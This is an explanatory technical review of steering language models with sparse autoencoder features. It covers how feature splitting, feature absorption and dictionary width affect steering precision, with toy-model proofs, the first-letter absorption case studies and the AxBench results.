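# How feature splitting, feature absorption and dictionary width affect the precision of steering with sparse autoencoders

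## Steering with a dictionary feature and how its precision is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to break that activity into many parts that a person can interpret one at a time. Each part is called a feature (many papers say "latent"), and the full list of features is called a dictionary. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning.

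Steering means changing what a model writes by altering its internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. One way to do this is to set the value of an SAE feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum value, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Steering with features is attractive because each feature might control a single concept. Whether a feature does so depends partly on how many features the dictionary holds and how they divide the model's concepts among them.

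### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. In the notation of *CircuitSteer* (2026), with h for the vector that enters layer l:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here F stands for the layer's attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP, which processes each token on its own. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token.

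Since every layer only adds, anything a researcher adds at a middle layer goes into the same sum and can influence any later component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point about the model's own components. This is why steering works, but it also makes steering hard to contain, because the later layers respond to the whole vector and not only to the part the researcher meant to change.

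SAE research assumes that a model represents each concept as a direction in this space, so moving further along the San Francisco direction represents that concept more strongly. Models seem to represent many more concepts than the vector has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and moving the vector along one also moves it slightly along others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

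### What an SAE computes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder reads an activation h and gives every feature a value, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those values:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c. The function σ keeps most of the values in z at zero. ReLU zeroes negative values, JumpReLU zeroes anything below a threshold that training sets for each feature, and TopK keeps the k largest values and drops the rest. Written out for a dictionary of n features, the decoder's output is a weighted sum:

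ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The vector dᵢ, column i of D, is the decoder direction of feature i, and researchers use it to steer. Row i of E determines when the feature fires. These equations don't require the two vectors to match, so what a feature writes can differ slightly from what it fires on.

The training loss has two main terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises feature activity, with λ setting the weight of the penalty. Templeton and colleagues define S as the sum of the feature values, each multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. Without that factor, training could reduce the penalty by pairing tiny values with very long directions. For Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give S as the number of features above zero.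 TopK needs no such term, because k already caps that number. Neither term measures whether features match human concepts, so any match is a by-product of training for accurate reconstruction from few active features.

The width of the resulting dictionary is its number of features, n. Its L0 is the average number of features active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all with an L0 under 300. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) have between 32,000 and 128,000 features, with exactly 50 or 100 active on each token. Width can overstate how many features are in use. About 65% of the features in the 34-million dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves around 12 million live ones.

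L0 affects what a single feature picks up. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track the first letter of a word across the Gemma Scope SAEs. At low L0, the best feature for a letter rarely fired on words that began with other letters, but it missed many that began with the right one. At high L0, it missed few of the right words but often fired on wrong ones. A comparison of two widths is therefore hard to interpret if L0 also differs.

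### Adding, clamping and zeroing

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αdᵢ

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α steers the model away from the concept. *Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen3 model that mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. A Chinese-language feature was strongly active, and suppressing it kept the answer in English.

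Clamping instead fixes the feature at a chosen value v. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen spell out, one first computes the error e = h − ĥ, then replaces zᵢ with v, decodes, and adds e back. The last step matters. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and an edit that dropped e could throw away much of the remainder along with making the intended change. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, do pass the decoder's output on without e, so their steered activations carry the SAE's own errors too. With e in place, everything cancels except the one feature:

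h′ = h + (v − zᵢ)dᵢ

So clamping is addition with a strength that varies from token to token. Zeroing, or ablation, is the case v = 0, which removes the feature's contribution, giving h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ. The following table shows the calculation for two tokens, one where the feature's value is 0 and one where it is 14.

| Intervention | Push along dᵢ where zᵢ = 0 | Push along dᵢ where zᵢ = 14 |
|---|---|---|
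| Add 10 | +10 | +10 |
| Clamp to 10 | +10 | −4 |
| Zero | 0 | −14 |

Addition uses only the decoder, so the push would be the same even if the encoder were badly wrong about where the concept occurs. Clamping also depends on the encoder, and zeroing depends on it completely, because zeroing does nothing where the feature fails to fire on a real instance of the concept. The −4 in the table shows a different problem, in which a clamp meant to strengthen a concept weakens it on the tokens where it was strongest. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, chose addition to avoid such sign flips.

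Strengths from different studies are not directly comparable because decoder directions can differ in length. Every direction in Gemma Scope has length 1, but *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports lengths from 0.87 to 2.14 among 40 features of Llama Scope, a similar set of autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. An α of 5 would move the activation by about 4 units for the shortest of these and almost 11 for the longest. Many studies express the strength as a multiple of the feature's maximum value, which makes comparison easier, but they still search for a setting that works because the useful range can be narrow. Arad and colleagues steered a Gemma 2 model with a feature that promotes the word "hair". A low strength left the text unchanged, a middle one gave a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, and a high one gave "hair" over and over.

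### Four meanings of "precise"

People who call steering precise can mean at least four things, and a feature can have one of these virtues without the others.

One is the target effect, which means that the concept appears in the output. A feature's firing pattern is weak evidence that steering with it will have this effect. Arad and colleagues describe a feature that fires reliably on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". They found that features closely tied to particular input tokens are mostly in early layers, that features that promote particular output tokens are mostly in late layers, and that few features are of both kinds.

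Precision can also mean low collateral, where little changes outside the target concept. Duan measures this with a second SAE further up the model, counting how many of its commonly active features move by more than 0.05 under steering. The count is divided by the overall size of the change in the logits, so that a feature does not look clean just because it is weak. For a small push, the change in a later feature is roughly α times the dot product of the decoder direction dᵢ with the direction to which that later feature is most sensitive. A dᵢ that overlaps with many such directions should therefore move many features at once.

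Steering is stable if the same push has the same effect in different contexts. Duan measures this by the cosine similarity between the change in the logits in each context and the average change, ignoring the sign; a score of 1 means that all the effects lie along one line. On fresh text, the groups of GPT-2 small features with the highest and lowest predicted cleanliness had average scores between 0.54 and 0.61. In Llama 3.1 8B, both groups averaged a little above 0.2, so the same vector had rather different effects from one passage to the next. The strength was 1 throughout, and some of the difference between the models may be due to scale.

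The last, and the hardest to measure, is coverage, which is whether steering with the feature affects the whole concept rather than just one case of it. Templeton and colleagues could check whether the concept was present when a feature fired by having a model grade the text. They had more trouble checking whether the feature fired whenever the concept was present, because that takes an unbiased sample of everything the concept includes. Jørgensen and Hansen note that a feature that scores well on one of these checks and badly on the other probably tracks a sub-category or a super-category of its label. If the intervention zeroes the feature, it misses every case the encoder misses. If it adds the feature's direction instead, a gap in the encoder's coverage only suggests a gap in the intervention, and one has to look at what the steered model writes.

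Low collateral and poor coverage can occur together, as in this invented example. Someone wants to steer a model on the topic of San Francisco, but the dictionary has separate features for Alcatraz, the Presidio and other places instead of one for the city. They set the Alcatraz feature to zero on all text. If 8 of 100 passages about San Francisco are about Alcatraz, only those 8 change, because the feature was already at zero in the other 92 and in text on other subjects. Collateral is close to zero, but coverage is only 8%. Adding the feature's direction would probably be just as narrow. The model would bring up Alcatraz with few side effects, and a higher strength would make it talk more about Alcatraz rather than the rest of the city.

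### The AxBench score

Many steering studies report a single number from AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AXBENCH*. A model answers ordinary instructions while someone steers it towards a concept, and a second model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: whether it includes the concept, whether it addresses the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

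score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The combined score also runs from 0 to 2, and unequal ratings pull it below their ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0 rather than their average of 1.33, so a model that repeats the concept and ignores the question scores 0. For each concept, the benchmark uses ten instructions and tries 14 strengths. It picks the best strength on half of the instructions and reports the score on the other half.

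Steering with SAE features scored an average of 0.165 across two sizes of Gemma 2, compared with 0.894 for asking for the concept in the prompt. Raising the strength lowered the instruction rating for every steering method. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing, for each concept, the feature that best detected it in labelled text. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. That fits the split between encoder and decoder, because the features were chosen for how well their encoders detected the concept, while steering by addition uses only the decoder. The choice of features also partly explains the low average. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with a clear effect on the output, their score at one layer of the larger model rose from 0.293 to 0.546.

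The AxBench score combines the target effect with a coarse check on collateral. It measures little of stability and barely measures coverage, because the benchmark takes its concepts from the descriptions of individual SAE features. A feature labeled "Alcatraz" can get full marks for producing text about Alcatraz, while San Francisco as a whole is tested only if some feature has that label.

### What changes as the dictionary grows

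Wider dictionaries have features for more concepts. The two larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contained a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the model could list them all. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion live features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Some of the extra features in a wider dictionary divide concepts that a smaller one already covers. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

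In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature of a smaller dictionary. In feature absorption, the feature for a specific concept takes over the direction of a more general concept, and the general feature stops firing on the specific concept. In feature hedging, a dictionary with too few features mixes parts of correlated concepts into its features.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, attribute absorption to the sparsity term of the loss and hedging to the reconstruction term. They find that widening a dictionary worsens absorption, while narrowing it to reduce absorption worsens hedging. For steering, a wider dictionary could give a cleaner direction for the intended concept or a direction for only part of it, and the effect may differ between adding a concept and removing one.

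## Why a "starts with S" feature does not fire on the word "short"

One feature in Gemma Scope fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short". The language model can spell "short", and a simple classifier can identify the first letter from the model's activations, so the failure comes from the SAE's dictionary. Chanin and colleagues traced this failure, called feature absorption, to the pressure for sparsity in SAE training. They showed it first in artificial data, where they knew the true concepts, and then in Gemma 2 2B.

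### A toy model with four concepts

The toy model represents four concepts as mutually orthogonal unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Each activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. Concept 0 occurs with probability 0.25, and concepts 1, 2 and 3 with probability 0.05 each. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four features on 100 million of these activations. This should be close to the easiest version of the task, since there is one feature for each concept and no superposition.

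When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. Each feature fired on one concept and wrote that concept's direction.

The second run differed from the first only in when concept 1 could occur. Concept 1 now appeared only alongside concept 0, at the same overall rate of 5%, so a fifth of the activations with concept 0 also contained concept 1. This makes concept 0 a parent and concept 1 its child, just as "starts with S" is a parent of "short". The SAE still recovered concepts 2 and 3 exactly. Feature 0 still wrote the direction of concept 0, but it fired on concept 0 only when concept 1 was absent. Feature 1 correctly fired on concept 1, but its decoder direction had become the sum of both concepts' directions, so it wrote both when the concepts occurred together.

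### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the hole

Both arrangements rebuild every activation perfectly, so the reconstruction error cannot separate them. The number of active features can:

| Concepts present | Probability | Active features, one per concept | Active features, with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.05 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 only | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

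The table leaves out concepts 2 and 3, which contribute the same amount either way. The reduction of 0.05 equals the probability that the child occurs.

Chanin and colleagues turn this count into a proof by moving gradually from one arrangement to the other. Write p and c for the directions of the parent and the child, again of length 1 and at right angles, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

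parent's feature: encoder p − δc, decoder p

child's feature: encoder c, decoder c + δp

If the activation is p, the parent's feature has the value 1, the child's has the value 0, and the output is p. If the activation is p + c, the parent's feature has the value 1 − δ and the child's has the value 1. The output is then

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

so reconstruction is perfect for every δ. Now let q be the probability that both concepts occur and r the probability that the parent occurs alone. The average sum of the two feature values is

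q(2 − δ) + r

which falls at rate q as δ rises. Whenever the child occurs at all, more absorption means a lower loss.

The child's decoder direction gets longer as δ grows, and some SAEs penalize that length. This weakens the incentive to increase δ but does not reverse it. In the form that Templeton and colleagues used, the penalty for an activation with both concepts is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.41 at δ = 1.

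A more serious limit is that the proof compares only dictionaries of this one form. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the proof does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) asks which pairs of features can remain at a minimum of the loss, whatever the data. A pair can do so if each feature still covers its full range of values while the other is off. "Labrador" and "dog" fail this test, because "labrador" is always zero when "dog" is zero. Dorrell shows that such a pair is unstable at every nonzero angle between the two directions.

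The pair becomes stable if the features never fire together. Splitting achieves this by replacing the "dog" feature with features for individual breeds, while absorption keeps a "dog" feature that in practice excludes any breed with its own feature. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting. The theory assumes an ideal encoder, which real SAEs lack, but a check on an SAE for GPT-2 small was consistent with it. Among 3,700 active features, no pair broke the condition on the type of text used in training. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, which the SAE was not trained on.

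Absorption also occurs in TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained one on 12 concepts with an average of two active features per activation. The general feature again failed to fire when the specific one did, and the specific feature's decoder direction again mixed the two concepts. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees a place among the active features, which the SAE can use to reconstruct something else.

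### Features 6510 and 1085

First letters are a convenient test for a real model because everyone agrees on the right answer. Chanin and colleagues showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then a word whose first letter it had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation at the word's token. The weights of the S probe give a direction for "starts with S", and they looked for the SAE feature whose encoder was closest to that direction.

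In the layer 3 dictionary with 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, the "starts with S" feature was feature 6510. Its F1 score was 0.81, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its firings that fall on S words) and recall (the share of S words on which it fires). In a sample prompt full of S words, it fired on all of them except "short", where feature 1085 fired instead. Judging by its other firings, feature 1085 is about the word "short" itself, including variants such as "SHORT".

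The decoder direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510, so someone scanning the dictionary for S features could easily miss it. But its activation on "short" is about five times that of feature 6510, presumably measured on words where feature 6510 fires, since feature 6510 is at zero on "short". The two factors roughly cancel, so "short" gets about as much of the S direction as other S words do.

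To test whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues set features to zero one at a time, keeping the SAE's error term in place. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Zeroing feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5.

That result has two readings. The model might use the S component of feature 1085, or it might recognise the word "short" and work out the spelling from there. So they removed the probe's direction from the feature before zeroing it. With s for the probe direction at length 1, the edited decoder direction is

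d′ = d − (d·s)s

Zeroing the feature then had almost no effect on spelling, even though the edit had removed only about 1.4% of the squared length of d (a cosine of 0.12). I think this is the most convincing evidence in the study, because it rules out the idea that feature 1085 matters only as a sign of which word is present. It also means that zeroing feature 6510 would not change the spelling of "short".

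### How often absorption happens

A missed word is not enough to establish absorption, since a feature can miss words for other reasons. A letter can also have more than one legitimate feature. In a layer 0 dictionary, feature 7112 fires on words that begin with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 on words that begin with a capital "L". This is ordinary splitting, and the two features together leave no hole. Chanin and colleagues therefore count absorption in four steps:

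1. Find the letter's main features. Train a classifier on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on, and accept each extra feature only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. In a typical case of splitting, the second feature adds about 0.08 and each later one less than 0.01.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main feature is at zero.
3. Estimate how much each active feature matters to the spelling of those words, using a sample of 200 if there are more.
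4. Count a word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the runner-up by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe gets 1,000 S words right, the main features miss 150 of them, and 90 of those pass the last step and count as absorbed. The rate is then 9%, although the main features miss 15%.

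These rules probably undercount. They leave out words where several features share the absorbed direction, and words where the main feature still fires weakly.

Across the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 and 65,000 features, the absorption rate was higher in the wider dictionaries and at low L0. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* puts the highest mean rates at about 0.35. The rate differed a lot between letters but showed no clear pattern by layer. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs that they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK SAEs. The effect of L0 fits the proof, because a stronger push for sparsity increases the benefit of avoiding each firing. Width probably matters because a wider dictionary has room for more features like 1085, each of which can absorb the letter.

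Raising L0 reduces absorption but makes features fire on wrong words more often, so F1 peaked at an intermediate L0, about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. These figures are averages, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, so one setting cannot suit every concept in a dictionary.

The measurements stop at layer 17. By about layer 18, the model's attention has moved the first letter from the word's token to the position where the model answers, so zeroing a feature at the word no longer changes anything. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, avoids the problem by replacing the zeroing step with a projection. It checks how much of the probe's direction in the activation comes from each feature. For feature i, that share is

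zᵢ(dᵢ·s) / (h·s)

This works at every layer and takes less compute, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed direction. It is also unclear how large a difference in score has to be to matter. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the suite's other measures and found two of them unfit for comparing SAEs, but left out the absorption measure because it diagnoses one specific failure.

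### Partial absorption and tied weights

In the first toy model, every concept had the same strength whenever it occurred. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little, the parent's feature no longer switched off completely:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Value of parent's feature | Value of child's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
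| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's feature adds the two concepts in a fixed ratio, so it cannot adjust when only the parent changes. If its decoder direction has length 1, a value of 1.27 supplies 1.00 of the child and about 0.78 of the parent. The parent's feature makes up the difference, which is 0.22 in the second row and 0.12 in the third. In the last row, the child's feature supplies slightly too much of the parent. The parent's feature cannot take a negative value to correct this, so it stays at zero.

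Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. In another run, where the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. The degree of absorption depends on the penalty. In a similar toy experiment, quadrupling the penalty's weight pushed the parent's feature to zero whenever the child was present. The child's feature then added some of the parent's direction even on the rare inputs where the parent was absent.

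In all of these cases, the encoder and decoder differ in the same way. The parent's encoder has a negative child component that its decoder lacks, and the child's decoder has a parent component that its encoder lacks. Tying the weights prevents this by making each feature read and write along the same vector. A child's feature that wrote c + δp would also have to read along c + δp, so it would fire at δ whenever the parent occurred alone, and absorption would no longer lower the sparsity penalty.

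In the four-concept toy model, tied weights recovered every concept exactly. They also recovered the right directions for ten concepts in nine dimensions, though the reconstruction was no longer perfect. The experiments did not include a language model, where the loss of accuracy could be larger. Matryoshka training keeps the encoder and decoder weights separate and instead requires the first features to reconstruct the activation on their own.

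### A threshold for merging children into a parent

The proof shows that absorption lowers the training loss, but it does not give a threshold at which absorption begins. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive one in *HiPACE*, though for a different event that they also call absorption. In that event, the children lose their separate features and the dictionary represents the whole family by its parent.

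Their model has a parent direction v and children of the form v + αrᵢ. The vectors v and rᵢ all have length 1 and are at right angles, so α measures how far each child departs from the parent. Suppose k children are active at once, and each active feature costs λ. There are two pure strategies:

one feature per child: cost = λk

one feature for the parent: cost = λ + α²k

The first reconstructs the activation exactly. The second uses a single feature but loses the part that distinguishes the children, which adds an error of α²k. The parent alone is at least as cheap once λ reaches

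λc = α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five. Families whose members often occur together and differ little should merge first. With one active child there is no threshold, because the parent alone always gives a higher loss. A single word cannot be both "short" and "sharp", so only one child is active, and the formula cannot explain why feature 6510 does not fire on "short". The HiPACE study lists skipped instances among the things its theorem does not predict.

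Directly comparing losses in simulated data matched the threshold to within about 5% in all 30 settings. SAEs trained on such data came close to the threshold in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a parent feature alongside features for what was distinctive about the children.

The evidence from a real model is weaker. The researchers' preregistered test on Pythia-160m, a small open language model, gave a correlation of +0.41, where they had predicted −0.6 or lower. They traced the failure to family size and developed a new measure, which compares how well the dictionary matches a family's shared direction with how well it matches the family's individual members. On new families of nouns, this measure gave correlations in the predicted direction, −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. The researchers fixed the measure before looking at those families, which makes the result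 more credible, but the two layers needed different versions of it. The SAEs were also TopK models, which have no λ to compare with the threshold.

### Beyond first letters

Direct measurements of absorption have relied almost entirely on spelling. *SAEBench* motivates its score with pairs such as India and Asia, or pig and mammal, but computes it on first letters. Spelling gives every word a correct label, whereas people would often disagree about which tokens count as instances of "Asia".

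Even for letters, the hierarchy may be less tidy than the example of "short" suggests. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) revisited the first-letter task with 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In a TopK dictionary with 4,000 features, the best feature for S tracked something like "s near the start of the word". It missed 682 S tokens, 306 of which were absorbed by a feature for the fragment "st". Because that feature also fired on "estanding", it is not a true child of "starts with S". Almost none of the absorbing features were true children, and about half of the tokens they fired on began with another letter.

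The result for feature 1085 still holds, because its causal test doesn't depend on this finding. But the finding suggests that absorption in real dictionaries often involves overlapping concepts, whereas the toy proof assumes a child that lies wholly inside its parent. As L0 grew, the parent's feature also became more likely to fire when the child's did, with the probability rising from 0.41 in the sparsest SAEs to 0.91 and then 0.99. By the last stage, the features were so broad that they responded to several concepts.

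The same study looked briefly at meaning. A clean hierarchy would nest the features for weekdays inside the feature for "time", but in 60% of cases they were not nested. This is compatible with absorption but does not demonstrate it, because nobody removed the "time" direction from a weekday's feature to see what the model lost. Dorrell's check on GPT-2 small covered features of every kind and found no strictly nested pairs, but it did not include that causal test either. A wider test may now be easier, since Zhang, Lin and colleagues estimated absorption without a probe, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.975 with the probe-based rates.

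## Steering with one split feature or with the whole group

After ordinary splitting, the narrower features together cover what the broad feature covered, whereas absorption leaves a general feature inactive on some inputs where it should fire. But splitting leaves no single direction for the whole concept, so anyone who wants to steer on it must either pick one of the narrower features or combine several.

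### From one base64 feature to three

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described feature splitting in a small one-layer language model. A dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three. One fired mostly on letters in base64, one mostly on digits, and one on base64 that decodes to readable text. A dictionary of 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

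The split features also differ in which tokens they promote. The letter feature and the digit feature promote mostly the same tokens, but the digit feature promotes digits much less, probably because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token never follows another. Steering with the digit feature would probably produce base64 with few digits. Another broad feature fires on "the" in mathematical prose and promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the widest of the three dictionaries, its machine-learning version promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and its algebra version promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". Templeton and colleagues later saw the same pattern at a much larger scale, when the San Francisco feature split into two and then eleven.

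Related features had decoder directions at small angles to each other, which is encouraging for combining them. But some features both split and merged from one width to the next, so the families did not form neat trees.

A single dictionary can also reveal splitting if labels for the concept are available. K-sparse probing, the test Chanin and colleagues used to find a letter's main features, shows a split as a jump in F1 when the classifier gets one more feature. For the letter L, F1 jumped with the second feature because lowercase "l" and capital "L" had separate features. For N, F1 stayed almost flat as features were added. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

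This test finds features that jointly detect a concept, but it does not check whether their decoder directions, which matter for steering, are at all similar.

### How many features of a wider dictionary are new

A wider dictionary adds new features as well as splitting existing ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two with a method called stitching, which inserts one feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

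They applied this to eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. Since there are too many combinations to test, they adopted a rule of thumb: a feature is new if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Bussmann and Leask (2024), in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on the same work, checked the rule on all 1,536 features of the second-smallest dictionary by inserting each into the smallest:

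| Highest cosine with the smaller dictionary | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (new) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (refinement) | 281 | 598 |

By this rule, 657 features (43%) were new. One of them fires on "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the closest direction in the smaller dictionary is only about 0.3. The rule works well for new features, 96% of which lowered the error, but less well for refinements. Nearly a third of the refinements also lowered the error, so they presumably captured something that the smaller dictionary lacked.

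Chance differences between training runs cannot explain so many new features. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal width, 94% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with 57% here. In Gemma Scope, the threshold separating new features from refinements was closer to 0.4, so two features there can overlap in function even when their directions differ considerably.

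Some refinements resembled several features of the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square then activates two of them. A wider dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Training for sparsity therefore favours features for combinations, even if colour and shape are independent.

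To look for combinations in a real dictionary, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features, with about four active for each direction. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Such combinations could cause side effects in steering, since adding the Einstein direction should also push the model a little towards German and towards words with a capital E. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest may be specific to individual features, or the meta-SAE may have been too small to capture it.

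These results cast some doubt on Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would find the model's "true features" and that smaller dictionaries summarise them. If the conjecture is right, a split feature is closer than the broad feature to what the model really uses. But if split features are often combinations of more basic ones, the narrower dictionary may contain those basic features, and extra width partly recombines them.

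Leask and colleagues also tested concept removal on GPT-2 small. They zeroed up to 50 features chosen for one concept, which should make a classifier for that concept fail without affecting classifiers for other concepts. On two datasets, wider dictionaries tended to do worse, though not every increase in width hurt performance. The limit of 50 may partly explain this, because a wider dictionary can spread a concept over more than 50 features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths for tasks such as steering, since they found no single width at which the dictionary was complete and none of its features were combinations of simpler ones.

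### What averaging does to the direction

Some simple geometry shows what a group of split features could offer. Suppose that a concept has the direction p in the model and that a wide dictionary has n features for it. Each feature's decoder direction is proportional to a shared part plus a private part:

p + a·rᵢ

The vectors p and r₁, …, rₙ all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and a is the size of the private part relative to the shared part. The cosine similarity between one feature and p is then

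1 / √(1 + a²)

In the mean of all n features, the shared part keeps its full size. The private parts point in different directions, so their mean has a length of only a/√n, and the cosine with p becomes

1 / √(1 + a²/n)

In practice, p is usually unknown, but the cosine between two features of the same family is easy to compute. Under these assumptions, this cosine equals 1/(1 + a²), the square of each feature's cosine with p. The table gives the cosine with p for two values of a.

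| Features averaged | a = 1 (cosine between siblings 0.5) | a = 2 (cosine between siblings 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Averaging a group of split features reduces movement away from the shared concept without strengthening the push towards it. If every decoder direction has length 1 and a = 1, a single feature at strength α moves the activation by 0.71α along p, and so does the mean of sixteen, but the movement perpendicular to p falls from 0.71α to 0.18α. Steering with the group therefore has fewer side effects if the researcher wants the broad concept. If the researcher wants a narrow one, such as Alcatraz rather than San Francisco, averaging removes the part that makes the feature useful.

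The assumptions can fail in several ways:

- The private parts may overlap. If all the features for angry language came from film reviews, each would contain some "film review", and averaging would not remove it. If such a common component makes up a quarter of each private part's squared length, the cosine for a = 1 can never exceed 0.89, however large the group.
- The private parts may cancel. The features for "l" and "L" might differ by opposite steps along one direction for letter case, and then the mean of just two would equal p.
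- Some members may not belong. Mixing four genuine features with four unrelated ones of the same length lowers the cosine for a = 1 from 0.89 to 0.76.
- The shared part may be tiny. In absorption, the feature for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S". Averaging sixteen features like that would give about 0.44.

A comment under *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* notes that split features might be alternatives that rarely occur together, or they might mix freely, as red, green and blue do in a colour. If they are alternatives, adding all of them at once creates an activation unlike any that the model normally produces, and the later layers could respond badly to it even if its cosine with p is high.

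### Weaker or merely narrower

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe another way in which splitting could weaken a feature. They analyse features from the weights alone, partly by multiplying each decoder direction by the matrices that determine which tokens the next attention layer reads from. About 54% of the features in a 16,384-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B concentrated their attention on a few targets, compared with about 10% in a 32,768-feature dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B.

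Splitting is one of several explanations that they suggest. Where a small dictionary has one feature that writes a vector x, a larger one might have two that write

βx and (1 − β)x

with β between 0 and 1. Each would then get only a fraction of the original score. If β = 0.5, both scores are half of what they were, and both features could fall below a threshold that the original passed.

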